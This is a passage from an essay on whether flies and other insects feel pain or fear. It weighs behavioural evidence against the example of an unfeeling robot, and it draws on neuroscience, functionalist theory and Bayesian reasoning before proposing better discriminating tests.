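Chittka and colleagues reply that the argument would also apply to mammals. An engineer could program a robot to behave like an injured mouse, but few people conclude from this that mice feel no pain. Chittka and colleagues add that machines can recognise faces too, but this does not show how people do it, let alone that people do it without any experience of seeing the faces.

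This reply to the robot argument is good on its own. A robot can produce the behaviour without feeling, but the animal may produce it in another way. Their further point, that nature has no room for creatures that merely "tick boxes" in tests of consciousness, is less convincing. A fly without feelings would stay away from its food because doing so kept its ancestors alive, not because it was pretending to feel.

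They also argue that if insects can learn, pay attention and avoid danger without consciousness, it is hard to explain why humans need consciousness to do the same things. This is a real difficulty, but it would be resolved if insects are conscious, or if consciousness is useful to humans for something else.

### The wiring and cost of pain

Adamo treats insects differently from mice because of differences in their brains. She describes studies in which patients with electrodes inside their heads moved a muscle as soon as they felt a painful laser pulse. The insula and the amygdala, two brain areas that respond to harm, became active more than 120 milliseconds before the earliest movements, even after the researchers allowed for the time the movement took. She takes this as a sign that the brain first processes harm unconsciously, and that pain follows when a wider network combines the signal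 with emotion and memory.

Insects seem to lack such a network. Two complex parts of their brains, the mushroom bodies and the central complex, process harmful stimuli, but each has few output neurons. A honeybee's mushroom bodies contain about 170,000 internal neurons but only a few hundred that carry signals out. The mushroom bodies also have no direct connections with the fan-shaped body, the part of the central complex that flies need to escape from harm.

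This evidence is stronger than the evidence from robots, but it depends on how closely a brain must resemble a human one to have experiences. Adamo acknowledges that any other brain will probably seem inadequate by comparison, and that insects might have a more modest experience with simpler wiring. She also notes that the two regions are indirectly connected. Biologists have completed much better maps of the fly's nervous system since 2019 and can now count these connections, but they still do not know how many an experience would require.

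Adamo also argues that if pain needed just 100 extra neurons, a fly's brain would use about 0.1% more energy, and natural selection should favor a solution that works equally well with less. But this assumes that feeling needs its own neurons. If feeling is part of how a brain evaluates harm, removing it would save no energy. Adamo accepts that sharing neurons would reduce the extra energy needed, but she still expects pain to require some extra wiring.

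Her most direct behavioural evidence is that adult insects of several species keep walking on damaged limbs, and some keep feeding while another animal eats them. Injured Mormon crickets eat their own organs. These observations count against pain, because an animal in pain would usually protect the injury. They do not settle whether flies feel pain, since flies that lose a leg become hypersensitive but still walk at normal speed.

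### A body to keep alive

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio connects feelings with the regulation of the body. According to *My Fear Is Not, and Never Will Be, Your Fear*, he describes emotions as "bioregulatory reactions" that prepare an organism to act, and feelings as mental representations of the bodily changes that accompany these reactions. For instance, a frightened person's heart speeds up, and the brain represents that change as part of feeling afraid. The neuropsychologist Mark Solms has a related view, in which feelings register how well an organism is meeting its bodily needs.

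Jaak Panksepp, who studied emotion in mammals, wrote the names of his basic emotion systems in capital letters, such as SEEKING and RAGE, to distinguish them from the ordinary words. According to *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions*, he still believed that many animals consciously experience these emotions in some way.

If feeling depends on keeping a body alive, a fly is more likely to feel than the robot or a language model, which an engineer can recharge or copy to another computer.

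In this account, whether a threat changes a fly's body matters more than whether its agitation persists. Chittka and colleagues cite some evidence that threats change flies' heart rate and metabolism. The next step would be to find out whether the fly's brain detects these changes and responds to them. Anderson and Adolphs call this detection interoception and think biologists could study it well in flies.

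However, they warn that an animal could have interoception without being aware of it. A phone detects when its battery is overheating and shuts down to prevent damage, but this is not a reason to think it feels hot. Damasio's account therefore also needs to claim that detection becomes feeling when the body is alive or when the brain represents the body in the right way. Experiments on flies have not tested either possibility.

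Researchers also disagree about which parts of the brain are needed for feeling. In 2016, Andrew Barron and Colin Klein argued that insects may have subjective experience, partly on the grounds that structures below the cortex are enough for it in humans. If so, insects' lack of a cortex would matter less. Adamo replies that most researchers now think human pain also requires the cortex. Even if she is right about humans, insects might use a different structure for the same purpose.

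Theories of this kind mainly affect the starting probability. Someone who thinks feeling requires a living body might give a computer program a 0.1% chance of feeling, and even the rarer property from the table would raise this only to 0.6%. The same property would raise the probability for a fly from 20% to 60%. Two people can therefore agree on how informative a test is and still disagree about how likely feeling is once the test is done.

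### The same organisation in a different material

Functionalists define a mental state by what causes it and what it does, whatever it is made of, just as a clock is something that keeps time, whether it is made of brass or silicon. Adolphs and Andler (2018) describe emotions this way, as functional states that all animals, including humans, can share.

Their claim concerns emotions. Anyone who extends it to feelings must reach the same conclusion about a fly and a machine that are organised in the same way. A critic might object that a computer simulation of a storm does not make anything wet, so a simulated brain need not feel anything. A functionalist could answer that a calculator really adds rather than simulating addition, and that feeling may be like addition in this respect.

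Functionalists do not have to treat the fly like the robot with one stored number, because the two are organised very differently. They would find it hard to justify treating the fly and a machine differently only if the machine matched the fly in the functions that matter for feeling, and theories differ about which functions those are.

Paul and colleagues describe two influential accounts of consciousness. In higher-order theories, a state is conscious only if the brain also represents that state. In global workspace theory, consciousness occurs when the brain broadcasts selected information to many specialised systems at once. The four properties require neither process, since a leaky integrator can have all of them without representing or broadcasting anything. The robot's alarm affects several kinds of behaviour through just two simple rules, so generalization, which might hint at broadcasting,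 can occur without it.

Paul and colleagues use Descartes to show why it matters whether a theory of consciousness is about functions or particular structures. Descartes linked consciousness to the pineal gland, a small structure in the middle of the brain. Many animals have one, but he denied that they were conscious, because he thought they lacked the human ability to use language and reason flexibly. He therefore gave function more weight than structure. Someone who did the same today would ask what flies' brains can do, rather than exclude flies just because they have no cortex.

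### Whether the robot makes the properties worthless

One unfeeling robot with the four properties is enough to prove that they do not guarantee feeling, but they could still be evidence of it. Doctors take a patient's temperature when they suspect an infection, even though heatstroke can also raise it. The properties would be worthless as evidence only if unfeeling systems showed them as often as feeling ones.

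The robot also shows how little the four properties require. Natural selection could probably produce them easily in an animal that felt nothing, since staying alert for a while after a predator has passed is useful. The illustrative example's assumption that 70% of unfeeling animals have the property therefore looks too low. If the figure were 90%, finding the property would raise the chance of feeling only from 20% to about 21%.

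The four properties are evidence of feeling only if a fly that feels is more likely to show them than a fly that does not. An unfeeling fly would probably show them too, since it would still have to eat and escape predators. Comparing flies with unfeeling objects such as stones, which do not stay agitated after a shadow passes, would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

Anyone who considers the four properties good evidence of feeling in flies must either count them as some evidence of feeling in the robot too or explain why they aren't. They could reasonably point to other differences, such as the fly's learning or its living body, but then the case for feeling in flies would rest mostly on those differences.

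The properties are therefore insufficient and, on their own, very weak evidence of feeling. Testing for them is still useful. Gibson's experiment could have shown that flies returned to their food as soon as the shadow passed, however many shadows they had seen. That result would have been some evidence against a fear-like state and would have made felt fear less likely, but the flies did not behave this way.

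### Signs that someone has built in

The same sign can be better evidence of feeling in an animal than in a machine designed to show that sign. A video game character limps because a programmer wanted it to, and it would limp whether or not it felt pain. Since the probability of a limp is close to 100% in both cases, Bayes' rule leaves a 20% chance of feeling at about 20%.

*A generic self-learning emotional framework for machines* is a less obvious case. It describes a program that learns from rewards and punishments, and whose internal signals form what its creators call a full range of recognisable, functional emotions. The researchers didn't write a separate rule for each emotion, but they did set out to create such emotions from rewards, punishments and predictions, so their success is not much evidence that the program feels them.

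Language models raise a similar problem on a larger scale, because they could learn from human writing to express distress in the right situations even if they felt nothing.

Chittka and colleagues reply to the robot argument by pointing to the differences between engineering and evolution. Engineers know what result they want, and they build it with different parts under different constraints. This is a good reason not to assume that flies work like robots. But natural selection also favours useful behaviour regardless of what the animal feels, so such behaviour is not evidence of feeling just because it evolved.

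A sign is weaker evidence of feeling if its origin would explain it equally well without feeling. Suppose researchers bred flies for fifty generations, each time keeping those that stayed off their food the longest after a shadow. A slow return to food would then be weaker evidence in these flies than in wild ones, although both are living animals. A sign in a machine would deserve more weight than a programmed limp if nobody had trained the machine to show it and the machine could not have copied it from people. The hidden trace that makes some language models prefer one meaningless zone to another is closer to such a sign, although it may be only a memory.

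There is also more reason to suspect feeling in flies than in machines, because flies and humans inherited dopamine, serotonin and many genes from a common ancestor. If feeling is part of how these chemicals guide behaviour in people, it may be part of how they do so in flies. But the ancestor lived more than 500 million years ago, and nobody knows whether it felt anything or whether feeling evolved later in our own branch.

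### Tests that would discriminate better

A better test would be one that animals with feelings often pass and animals without them rarely do. Researchers have proposed several such tests, and the evidence that flies pass them is stronger for some than for others.

| Test | What the animal would do | Flies so far |
|---|---|---|
| Trade-offs | Accept more harm for a better reward | Hunger makes them less likely to jump from heat |
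| Wound-tending | Protect or clean an injury in a way that suits the circumstances | Grooming can occur without a head, and the leg-loss studies did not test for wound care |
| Self-administered painkillers | Seek a painkiller when injured but not otherwise | Some painkillers affect them, but the leg-loss studies offered no choice |
| Memory of a state | Remember which odour went with the worse state | They avoid odours linked to shock, which is simpler |

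Trade-offs interest researchers because an animal that weighs a burn against a meal has to compare two very different things. Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020), in *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, describe valence as a "common currency" for such decisions. The physiologist Michel Cabanac had proposed that pleasure is this currency. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* points out that his idea explains how an animal might choose but doesn't show that every such choice involves conscious pleasure. *The evolutionary functions of consciousness* reports that Simon Brown and Jonathan Birch have examined what valence contributes to resolving these trade-offs.

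Hungry flies jump from extreme heat less readily than fed ones. Headless flies can still jump, but hunger doesn't affect how readily they do, so the adjustment must involve the brain. (Khuong and colleagues got no escape response from headless flies, but they stimulated a leg with electricity rather than heat.) This is a simple trade-off, since hunger could just turn down the response to heat without the fly comparing anything.

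Even the robot with one stored number makes a crude trade-off between its alarm and its need to charge. A stricter test would combine several temperatures with several strengths of sugar and let each fly learn which odour goes with which combination. The fly would then have to choose between the odours from memory, without the heat or sugar present. Chittka and colleagues note that Forel already gave special weight to such choices. They would rule out a fixed reflex, but not a machine with a larger memory.

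Wound-tending looks like more direct evidence of pain, because the animal attends to the injured part. But simple grooming would not be evidence of pain in flies, because even headless flies groom the abdomen when its nociceptors are active. Researchers would need to test whether injured flies clean or protect a wound for days, and whether they delay doing so when a predator or a mate is near.

It would be even stronger evidence if injured flies chose to take a painkiller that uninjured flies ignored. The closest result is that males deprived of mating seek out alcohol. This is suggestive, but flies find alcohol rewarding anyway, so the males may be seeking a reward rather than relief. A painkiller that uninjured flies ignore would avoid this problem, but injured flies might still learn to choose it because it reduces activity in the neurons that signal harm, whether or not that activity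 hurts.

The language model OLMo has already passed something like this test, since it used a tool to cancel negative steering more often than positive steering. Few people would conclude that OLMo is more likely than a fly to feel pain. The same choice would be better evidence of feeling in a fly, because OLMo could be imitating people.

Mason and Lavery (2022), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, propose testing whether an animal remembers what state it was in. Researchers would expose animals to different odours or places while the animals were, for example, hungry, threatened or receiving a rewarding drug. They would later test whether the animals could identify which odour or place had accompanied the worse state.

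An animal could pass an easy version of this test just by avoiding the odour that predicted harm, which flies can do. To rule this out, researchers could reward flies for choosing the odour that had gone with the worse state, then test them with new pairs of odours and new kinds of bad state. A fly that had learned only to avoid harmful odours would choose wrongly. One that succeeded would be using information about its own past states, which is closer to what higher-order theories require. It is far from certain that a fly could learn such a rule, and failure might only mean the task was too hard.

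Each test also requires knowing how often a system without feeling would pass it. This is best studied in people, because they can say whether they felt anything. Adamo notes that people with a completely severed spinal cord still flex the ankle after a shock to the foot, but feel no pain. Withdrawal is therefore a poor sign of pain even in humans. Paul and colleagues suggest looking more generally for the functions of emotion that need a conscious component.

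Researchers could, for instance, show people threatening images too briefly for them to notice, then test whether they give up more money to avoid a mild shock. If only people who reported fear made this trade-off, it would be a good sign of felt fear in humans. If people who reported no fear made it just as often, it would be a poor sign in humans, and there would be little reason to expect it to work better in flies. Even with a good result in humans, applying the test to flies would still rest on an assumption that Mendl and colleagues identify, that behaviour and feeling are linked in the same way in an animal so distantly related to us.
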